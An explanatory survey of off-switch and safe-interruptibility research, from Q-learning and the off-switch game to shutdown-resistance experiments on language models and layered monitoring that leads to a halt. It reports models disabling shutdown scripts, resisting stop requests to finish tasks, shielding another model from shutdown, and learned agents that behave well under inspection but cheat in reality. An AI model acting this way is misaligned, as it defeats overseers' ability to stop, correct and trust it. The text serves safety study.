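Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards a target. If the agent received reward r and arrived in state s′, the targets are:

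Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, the action the agent takes next)

Here γ is the discount. Suppose the agent in the two-state example estimates that, in the second state, a is worth 2 and b is worth 1. It takes a in the first state, earns 1, and then the operator forces it to take b. Q-learning's target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because it uses the value of the best action, which is still a. Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, because it uses the value of the action the agent actually took, b. After many such updates, Sarsa's estimate for a in the first state falls below 1.75, and the agent comes to prefer b, which it values at 1.8.

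Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn the best policy while the agent follows another one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is safely interruptible, given enough exploration. Sarsa is on-policy, meaning it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including interruptions. They prove that Sarsa is not safely interruptible.

The repair replaces one term in the target, the action that the agent takes next, with an action drawn from the agent's own policy as it would be without the interruption. In the example, that action would nearly always be a, so the target would return to 2. Orseau and Armstrong call the result Safe-Sarsa and prove that it has the property.

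### What the guarantee requires

The proofs require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. If every press of the button worked, the robot might never find out what happens when it walks on, so θ has to stay below 1 during learning. Under one schedule that meets the proofs' conditions, the agent explores at random with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state, and an interruption takes effect with probability 1 − 1/√n. The button then has a 90% chance of working on the 100th visit and a 99% chance on the 10,000th. The chance of an uninterrupted random action is at least 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n, and since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent keeps trying every action indefinitely.

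On that schedule, the button has no effect on the first visit. Designers can make it work 99% of the time from the start by using 1 − 0.01/√n, but uninterrupted exploration then becomes a hundred times rarer. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the probability could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa also assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. A robot that can break at the bottom of a cliff violates this assumption. Orseau and Armstrong therefore considered an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, including environments with irreversible mistakes. With small changes, this agent satisfies the weaker version of the definition. They offered it as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected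 reward. It shows that an agent can be both extremely good at learning and indifferent to interruption, but no computer could run this agent, and the result applies only in the limit.

The most important assumption for safety is that the reward function is correct. A safely interruptible agent learns the best behaviour for the reward its designers chose. If they chose badly, the operator can repeatedly stop the resulting behaviour, but the agent will learn nothing from being stopped, because the method prevents interruptions from affecting what it learns.

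The agent also has no reason to protect its off-switch. If the shortest route to its goal ran over a button that disables the switch, it would press the button on the way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which Armstrong was affiliated, therefore described interruptibility as one piece of corrigibility. According to MIRI, the 2016 paper is about agents that are indifferent to people overriding their actions, while earlier work was about agents that are indifferent to people changing their goals. A corrigible agent, in MIRI's sense, would also help people correct it.

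### The off-switch experiment

In 2017, Leike and colleagues tested the prediction on neural networks in the warehouse gridworld with the interruption tile and the button that disables it. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not.

Rainbow's result depended on which action it recorded when it was interrupted. The agent had usually chosen to go left, towards the goal, but the environment replaced this with "up", which kept it in the same cell. The researchers had to alter Rainbow so that it recorded "up". It then correctly learned that going up in that cell is useless. If it had recorded "left", it would have learned that going left often leaves it stuck, and the detour to the button would have looked worthwhile.

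The researchers also turned off one of Rainbow's features, which calculates targets from several steps of experience instead of one. Those steps include whatever the agent was forced to do, so the feature makes the algorithm partly on-policy. Engineers normally use it to speed up learning, and few would expect it to affect interruptibility.

Ignoring interruptions has a drawback, which the same paper demonstrated in another gridworld. The agent can drink a flask of whisky on its way to some gold. The whisky earns 5 points, but afterwards 90% of the agent's moves are random and it struggles to reach the gold, worth 50. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning estimates what the agent could earn if it followed the best policy from then on, and the agent can't reliably follow that policy after drinking. When the researchers replaced Rainbow's update rule with Sarsa's, the agent learned to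 walk around the flask.

Leike and colleagues mention other possible remedies for the off-switch problem, such as finishing the interrupted episode in simulation or leaving the agent uncertain about its goal. They also admit that their hidden score is an imperfect test because it counts only uninterrupted episodes. An agent that knew in advance which episodes would be interrupted could do anything in them without affecting its score.

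### The learning objective matters more than the on-policy label

The 2017 results suggested that off-policy algorithms ignore interruptions and on-policy ones do not. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), Langlois and Everitt showed that this rule is wrong. They extended the Markov decision process with a function, P(a | π, s), that gives the probability of each action actually occurring in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function can represent interruptions, damaged motors, and constraints on a robot's movements, among other cases. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the agent's network and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied.

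Their version of the repaired Sarsa, Virtual Sarsa, is on-policy but ignores the modifications, as Q-learning does. How an algorithm responds to modifications depends on the objective it satisfies in the limit. Evolution strategies, which try many policies and keep the ones that get the most reward, account for every modification. Ordinary Sarsa accounts for future modifications but not for any modification to its current action.

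Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways to evade a supervisor. An agent can change its surroundings, for example by disabling the switch or hiding. It can also change its policy so that the supervisor has no reason to intervene, for example by looking harmless under inspection. Ordinary Sarsa has an incentive only to change its surroundings, evolution strategies have an incentive to do both, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have no incentive to do either.

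The test uses an agent that chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Completing the task honestly earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3. 10% of the time, the agent gets the task it did not choose. The table also shows how the algorithms behaved in slightly modified versions of the two gridworlds. The average rewards follow from the rules of the task and the policies the agents learned.

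| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off-switch | Drinks whisky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

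An agent that chose the real task and always completed it without cheating would earn 1.8 on average. The evolution strategy beat that by behaving well in the simulation and cheating in reality. Q-learning earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt argue that it is probably the best of the four for the supervisor, because it cheats openly and so reveals that the reward is faulty. A learning rule that ignores the supervisor's interventions therefore also gives the agent no incentive to fool the supervisor's tests, which connects enforcement to monitoring more closely than the need for both tools does.

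No algorithm in the table handles both gridworlds correctly. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can solve this by choosing which actions the agent records. If the agent recorded the moves it intended while drunk, Q-learning would treat the stumbling as part of the environment and avoid the whisky. For the off-switch, the agent should record the move that actually happened, as Rainbow did. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which disturbances the agent should learn about, and the method works only when the disturbance depends on the agent's intended action in its current state, not on its whole policy.

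These results are for small tables of values after very long training. Even there, some runs of Virtual Sarsa in the off-switch world went back and forth between strategies, which the researchers attribute to their fixed learning rate.

### Several agents

Interruptions cause a further problem when agents learn from one another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns that both cars travel faster if it follows too closely. Adam can still brake at any time, but he no longer dares to, even on snow. Using a safely interruptible algorithm in each car would not prevent this.

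The original definition compares an agent with the best possible policy, but with several agents, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that the agents keep exploring everything and that interruptions do not change the probabilities of each update to an agent's estimates, given the current state, action and estimates.

Agents that can see one another's actions meet this requirement if they use a rule such as Q-learning, but agents that see only their own actions may not. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match, and interruptions push the first towards 0 and the second towards 1. If the second agent already prefers 1 and chooses at random 10% of the time, it plays 0 in 5% of rounds without interruptions. If interruptions take effect 90% of the time, that falls to 0.5%. The first agent then earns a point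 a tenth as often when it plays 0, and it can't tell that interruptions are the cause because it can't see the second agent's actions.

El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by telling every agent when an interruption has occurred and discarding the interrupted steps. Discarding them doesn't introduce the bias that Orseau and Armstrong warned about, because interruptions in this model don't depend on a step's outcome. If people chose which steps to label as interrupted after seeing where they led, discarding those steps could make a reachable state look unreachable.

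### Language models

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to language models through policy-gradient methods, which have no table of values. These methods make an action more likely if high reward followed it and less likely if low reward did. In the simplest version, the reward lost to an interruption directly affects the update. A2C, which disabled the switch, is a policy-gradient method.

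Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. A natural repair is to correct for the difference between the agent's own policy, π, and the policy it actually followed, b. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an approximate formula for this kind of update:

average of [π(a | s) / b(a | s)] × ∇ log π(a | s) × Q(s, a)

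The gradient term, ∇ log π, is the direction in which changing the network's weights makes the action more likely. Q must be the action's value under the agent's own policy, without later interruptions, so it needs a separate estimate.

As θ approaches 1, the ratio grows and learning comes to depend on a few rare events. When the button is pressed near the cliff, the robot's own policy walks on with probability 0.8, but the robot actually does so with probability 0.08, so each such step gets a weight of 10. If θ rises to 0.99, the weight is 100, and at θ = 1 there are no such steps to learn from. The ratio also corrects only the choice of action. A robot that people keep turning back will rarely see what lies beyond the cliff path, whatever weights its updates use. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), which uses the same ratio to construct steering directions, treats it as an approximation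 for this reason.

Langlois and Everitt included REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, in one small experiment. The agent chose among three options worth 1, 0 and −1, and the environment modified its choices to favour the options its policy made least likely. Q-learning always chose the best option and averaged −0.46, while the evolution strategy learned to choose mostly the worst and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices between the options worth 1 and 0, and averaged −0.54. It neither ignored the modification nor exploited it, and Langlois and Everitt left an exact account of its behaviour to future work.

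Another difference is that a language model usually reads a request to stop and then chooses how to respond, whereas the 2016 method kept interruptions out of the agent's observations. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted such requests into recorded coding sessions and tested seven current models. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that its operator sent the request. Over 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B on the second benchmark.

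Some models carried on even after the signature check had confirmed the request, and they often cited unfinished work as a reason. Training that rewards completed tasks might explain this, but the experiment did not vary the training, so it can't show the cause. It also can't show whether a model was ever interrupted during training. If a model never was, its learning rule had no interruptions to ignore, and safe interruptibility doesn't predict how it will respond to one.

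A model that stops too readily is also a problem. In tests without the signature check, Biyani and colleagues hid stop requests in files and query results that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none. Orseau and Armstrong had wanted agents to be interruptible only in ways their designers specify, such as by a digitally signed message.

Interruptions that an agent knows about in advance are even harder to handle. Orseau and Armstrong gave the example of a robot that people switch off every night at 2 a.m. The robot should not resist, but it should prepare, perhaps by putting down what it is carrying. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it cannot do this, and Orseau and Armstrong thought the problem might need a completely different solution. Language models can prepare, but not always in the way people intend. When Biyani and colleagues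 told models that they had used 95% of their token budget and must stop at once, Kimi K3 responded in one case that it had to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

Some recent research uses "interruptible" to mean nearly the opposite of the 2016 property. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests whether web agents can cope when a user adds to, revises or withdraws part of a request midway through a task. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) found that models interrupted during their reasoning sometimes gave wrong answers with high confidence. In both papers, a good agent learns from the interruption and changes what it does.

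### When designers settle the question

A developer can avoid the learning problem by training an agent without interruptions, freezing its policy, and then adding the interruption operator to the finished system as a form of enforcement. Orseau and Armstrong note that such an agent is safely interruptible if it has learned the optimal policy.

If an agent keeps learning while people interrupt it, how it learns to respond to the off-switch depends on which action the update uses, how many steps of experience go into each target, and whether the data record the action the agent intended or the one that was carried out. Engineers make these choices before any operator uses the off-switch, so an operator who finds that the agent has learned to avoid interruption can't fix the problem by improving the switch. The off-switch belongs under enforcement, where DeepMind's 2018 scheme put it, but training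 determines whether it stays useful. This is some reason to classify the problem under specification, as the gridworlds paper did.

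## Off-switches: when an agent has reason to leave its switch alone

A safely interruptible agent leaves its off-switch alone because it learned nothing about interruptions in training. Another kind of agent might have a reason to let people stop it. For example, it could treat a person reaching for the switch as evidence that it is about to make a mistake.

Everitt and colleagues distinguished three ways to remove an agent's motive for resisting shutdown. Designers can adjust its rewards so that it is indifferent to shutdown, make it behave as if shutdown will never happen, or leave it uncertain about its goal so that it has something to learn from people. Armstrong gave an early account of indifference in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A clever AI could respond by taking control of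 the detonator or the person, but it would have no motive to do so if it did not care whether the explosives went off.

Corrigibility requires more than indifference. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the original requirements are that the agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. Soares et al. found in *Corrigibility* (2015) that no proposal had yet met all their requirements.

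### The off-switch game

A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so once someone has switched it off, so even a robot with no fear of death has a motive to disable its switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal could remove that motive. In their game, a robot is considering one action, which is worth U to a person. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but does not know U, while the person does. The robot moves first and has three options:

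- It can act at once and bypass the switch, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, meaning that it announces the action and waits. The person then either lets it act, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

Without asking, the best the robot can expect is the larger of E[U], the average value of acting, and 0. A rational person allows the action exactly when U is not negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as both alternatives:

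E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So deferring to a rational person is never worse than acting or switching itself off, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Deferring yields 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The following table also covers a more confident robot and a person who makes the wrong decision 20% of the time.

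| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Defer to a rational person | Defer to a person who errs 20% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

The robot benefits from deferring only because the person's decision is linked to the value of the action. If the switch operated at random, waiting would give the robot a random mixture of U and 0, which can't beat the better of the two. Unlike a safely interruptible agent, the robot in this game accepts interruption because it can learn from the person's decision.

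### When the person makes mistakes

If the person errs 20% of the time, the confident robot in the table does better by bypassing the switch, since acting yields 8.5 and deferring yields 7.4. It would defer only if the person erred less than about 9.5% of the time. The less certain robot would defer at error rates of up to 43%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected this. They gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler does not, so giving the toddler control of the off-switch would be reckless. To study less extreme cases, they assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and allow an action with probability

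π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

A larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, the person would allow an action worth +10 in 73% of cases and one worth −20 in 12%. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is how quickly the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in the person's choice, and this value grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

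Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the bell curve and the particular formula for mistakes. They showed that five numbers settle what the robot does: the probability p that the action is good, its average gain g if good, its average loss l if bad, the probability r₊ that the person allows a good action, and the probability r₋ that the person blocks a bad one. Deferring beats acting when

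(1 − p) × r₋ × l > p × (1 − r₊) × g

The left side is the harm the person prevents, and the right side is the benefit the person blocks. With the confident robot and the person who errs 20% of the time, the harm prevented is 0.8 and the benefit blocked is 1.9.

In this version, the two kinds of mistake have very different effects. If the person never blocks a good action but lets a fifth of the harmful ones through, deferring yields 9.3, and the confident robot defers. If the person blocks every harmful action but also a fifth of the good ones, deferring yields 7.6, and the robot bypasses the switch. The robot therefore has a motive to get around a cautious supervisor but not one who approves everything, even though a supervisor who approves everything provides no protection.

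Wängberg and colleagues modelled a fallible person as a rational one who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes this setting as artificial and instead models a person who reasons as well as their limited abilities allow.

If an agent mishears a person's answer, the effect is the same as if the person had answered wrongly. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an AI assistant deciding whether to book a woman an expensive hotel. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking yields 40 on average. Asking yields 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she would refuse the booking whenever its value was negative. If the assistant mishears her answer more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better to book without asking. The same is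 true if the delay or inconvenience of asking lowers the value by more than 0.5.

A designer could give the robot more reason to defer by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful. If the evidence supports 95% confidence and the designer makes the robot believe 60%, it will defer to the person who errs 20% of the time. The person then gets 7.4 on average instead of 8.5. The loss grows faster when the robot has more actions to choose from. The added uncertainty may still be worthwhile as protection against errors the designer has not foreseen, which these calculations leave out.

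### When the person knows less than the robot

Even a perfectly rational person may lack information that the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an AI assistant with code for deleting some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

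| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the code does more harm than good on average, and agree on version 2.0. The average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The assistant can raise the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 by running the older code without asking and deferring only when it has the newer code. Bypassing the switch is therefore sometimes the best policy, even though the assistant shares the person's goals and the person makes no errors.

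If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make the final decision. This is a theoretical reason to pair monitoring with enforcement, because a person who knows everything the system knows can keep control of the switch without lowering the average result. But this guarantee does not extend to partial knowledge. Giving the person some more information, or allowing a limited exchange of messages, never lowers the best average result, but it can make the assistant defer less often.

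The same theorem also implies that an assistant that knows everything the person knows, including what the person wants, never needs to defer. As AI systems learn more about the world and their users, people may no longer have information that gives the systems a reason to defer.

### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

The game also assumes that the robot starts with correct beliefs about what might be good for the person. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a robot may ignore the person's recommendation when this assumption fails. In one example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In one robot out of ten, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the person recommends. The person therefore loses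 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than they could gain from the rest of the game.

Letting the person order a shutdown does not help. The faulty robot believes that carrying on is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth nothing, so it treats the order as a mistake. Its reason to obey comes from its model of what people want, and that model is faulty.

The person does better if designers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order regardless of its beliefs. The person can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does something else. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will take a route that avoids the switch if it can find one.

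Carey also tried making the robot indifferent by giving it a reward for shutting down equal to what it expected to gain by carrying on. The robot then lets the person use the switch if avoiding it has even a slight disadvantage, but avoids the switch if doing so brings even a trivial benefit, such as spare parts from the shutdown mechanism. A much larger reward makes the robot shut down even when it is working well.

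Neth adds that the robot may have reason to avoid learning. The argument for deferring resembles a theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. That theorem holds only for agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should allow for mistakes in its updating, and refusing free information can then be rational. Designers might also want an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such an agent sometimes avoids evidence because the evidence might mislead it.

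These criticisms don't refute the theorem, but they limit its use. Carey's is the most serious for off-switches, because people most need one when the other safeguards have failed. He recommends shutdown mechanisms that work as long as one small, verified component is correct, even if the robot's beliefs and goals are wrong.

### Changing what the agent prefers

Other researchers have tried to give agents preferences that do not conflict with shutdown. Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, roughly that an agent that would rather keep running than shut down will try to prevent anyone from pressing the button. Thorstad replies that the theorem describes the agent before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An urgent request to shut down may likewise persuade an agent that carrying on is dangerous,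 or the agent may care about respecting the request. That is plausible for an agent with roughly the right values, but a shutdown button is largely meant to protect against agents that lack them.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. Such an agent would prefer collecting two coins to collecting one in the same number of steps. But it would have no preference between a short run and a long one, so it would gain nothing by delaying a shutdown. In gridworld tests that Thorstad describes, agents trained this way collected nearly as many coins as possible for each run length and chose almost at random between lengths.

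Thorstad objects that this indifference can make an agent miss large rewards. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which gives the agent time to reach a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, but Thornley's kind of agent presses it only about half the time, and would do the same if the extra steps led to a thousand coins. Whether that loss is reasonable depends on how likely the agent is to resist shutdown without the training.

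*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes an agent whose ultimate goal is to shut down. If it learned how to escape people's control, it would turn itself off instead of doing harm. The shutdown would reveal that it had acquired a dangerous ability, so the off-switch would also serve as a monitoring device. Soares et al. had objected that such an agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm them.

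### Shutdown experiments on language models

Theory has not settled whether trained systems will resist shutdown. Thorstad examines an argument by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, who consider all the reward functions that would have led to perfect behaviour in training. They take a function that favours shutdown in a new situation and swap its reward for being off with its reward for some state to which the agent can keep returning. A sufficiently patient agent with the new function will avoid shutdown. If all these functions are equally likely and there are many such states, most agents will resist. Thorstad rejects the assumption that the functions are equally likely, because modern models generalise. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino garden snake, even if it has never encountered one.

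In 2025, Palisade Research tested whether language models would allow a shutdown. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it learned that its next request would shut down the computer. DIGIT reported that, in the first results, three OpenAI models prevented the shutdown at least once despite an explicit instruction to allow it. Codex-mini did so most often, in 12 of 100 runs.

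A later Palisade study, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, covered 13 models. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when not instructed to allow it. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if that interfered with its task, but only 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

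Some press coverage presented the results as evidence of a survival drive. According to ScienceAlert, Palisade thought a drive to complete the assigned task was a more likely explanation. It suggested that training on maths and coding problems might reward models more for getting around obstacles than for following instructions. Futurism reported that Palisade was still concerned, because models in the real world will often face conflicting instructions.

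### Google DeepMind's investigation

In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda published Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They built a similar environment and ran each version 1,000 times. The interpretability team later cited the investigation as an example of reading a model's reasoning first.

| Version | Gemini complied |
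| --- | --- |
| The instructions did not mention shutdown | 7% |
| The instructions told Gemini to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The instructions also said that shutdown took priority over the task | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model would replace Gemini, which would be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown came after the task | 100% |

These figures are not directly comparable with Palisade's. Palisade counted only successful attempts to prevent shutdown, whereas Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply. That includes trying to submit answers early, so the 7% compliance rate in the first row does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown 93% of the time.

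The researchers then read what Gemini wrote after it was told of the shutdown. Whenever it disobeyed an instruction to allow the shutdown, it wrote that it had to complete its main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those cases, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. The researchers concluded that Gemini was uncertain which of two instructions took priority.

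They tested this explanation by rewriting the instructions. In the new version, they also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes done nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Given the same wording, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of their runs. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well in Google DeepMind's environment, which suggests that small differences in wording explain part of the disagreement.

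BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a small December 2025 replication of Palisade's experiment. A participant in a one-week project used Palisade's code and measure and found that o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. With instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's, the model never resisted in another 100 runs. That result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the replication tested only one model.

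### Two readings of the same behaviour

Google DeepMind considers this an accident risk, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended, and not evidence that models pursue their own agenda. Its researchers accept that models may have a mild preference for self-preservation, but think results in this environment depend too much on wording to show it.

A reader of the post objected that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. The reader argued that staying on helps with almost any task, and that a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths has recognized this. On this view, the clearer instruction worked only because current models give even more weight to following instructions. The reader added that developers can't write a separate instruction for every harmful shortcut, and expected the underlying reasoning to become stronger as models train on longer tasks. One of the researchers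 replied that the experiment was evidence only of reasoning about a single assigned task, which is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation.

The version in which shutdown followed the task is the most informative. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted there too, at least sometimes, and none of the three models did. This is evidence against a strong survival drive but not against the reader's explanation, because a model that stays on only to finish its work has no reason to resist once the work is done. The two sides mostly agree about what Gemini was doing but disagree about how far that reasoning will extend to other situations, which an experiment with one kind of task can't settle.

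In terms of the off-switch game, Gemini behaved more like a robot with a fixed goal than one that defers because it is uncertain. The shutdown message gave no reason for stopping, so it was weak evidence that finishing the maths would do harm. The clearer instruction changed what Gemini was supposed to achieve but gave it no general reason to accept correction. *The Law of Stop* points out that even the firmest instruction is only one more consideration for a model to weigh.

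An operator could not have learned what to fix from the resistance rate alone. If unclear instructions caused the resistance, a few extra sentences were enough to fix it. If the model valued its survival, those sentences might have hidden the problem until the stakes were higher, and developers would have needed to retrain the model. Enforcement therefore depended on monitoring. To tell the two causes apart, the researchers had to read the model's reasoning, form a hypothesis and change one part of the situation at a time. The experiments mattered as much as the reading because a model's written reasons can differ from the actual causes of its behavior.

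### Later tests

Unclear instructions may not explain every later result. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported in 2026 that models sometimes protected other models from shutdown. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had a history of positive interactions with. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) contrasted this with Google DeepMind's finding that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of a goal. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that her team's prompts had no such emphasis.

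The shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues fit the task-conflict explanation better. Of the six kinds of request they used, telling the model that its task had been cancelled led to the least non-compliance on all three sets of tasks. In the recorded sessions with real developers, the non-compliance rate was 0.3% for that message and 2.7% for a plain request to stop. A model has less reason to carry on when there is little left to finish.

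Doubt about who sent the request also mattered. On one coding benchmark, 38.6% of non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious. When the researchers removed the means of checking a request's signature, non-compliance on that benchmark rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0% to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Refusing an unverified order can be sensible, since some of these models also ignored forged requests. This is a practical version of a question in the off-switch game, where a robot should defer only to someone whose decision is informative.

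The reasons a model states only partly show why it did not comply. On another benchmark, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no justification, and Biyani and colleagues warn that their labels do not establish a model's motives. Their tests also begin only when a request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would score as fully compliant.

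## From detection to a halt in deployed systems

The shutdown experiments tested whether a model will let people stop it. AI companies increasingly try not to depend on the model's cooperation. A language model writes one token at a time on computers that somebody runs, and if the operator stops those computers from calculating the next token, the model stops, whatever its goals are. Gemini could disable the shutdown in the maths experiments only because it had access to the shutdown script. Research on AI control studies external safeguards, such as halting the computation.

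### The steps from an alarm to a halt

In 2026, after its models had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI published much of its own sequence from detection to a halt. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors training runs and tests in which its stronger models can use tools.

The first signal comes from classifiers that run on the model's activations at every token, much as Google's probes do in Gemini. A suspicious score passes the case to automated investigators that use more computing power. These examine the model's actions, any available reasoning, and the whole sequence of events for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. By October there were four layers before any person became involved, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The company estimated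 in August that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Most of that presumably goes to the later layers, since probes use almost none.

In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's principle that a monitor should detect when it can't determine whether an action is safe, and should then reject the action or flag it for review. A monitor can apply this principle with two score thresholds, one that triggers review and one that blocks the action.

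Suppose that letting a harmful action through costs 1,000, blocking a harmless one costs 10, and asking a person to check costs 1. These numbers are invented. If the action is harmful with probability p, the average costs are:

allow: 1,000p

block: 10(1 − p)

review: 1

Human review costs less than allowing the action when p is above 0.1%, and less than blocking it when p is below 90%. The monitor should therefore send any action with p between those two values to a person.

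This assumes that the reviewer is always right and that the action waits for the decision. If the action goes ahead during the review and does immediate damage, the review can't prevent it. The monitor can then only allow or block the action, and blocking becomes the better choice once the probability of harm reaches about 1%. So when a system acts faster than people can check it, the operator has to block far more harmless actions to get the same protection.

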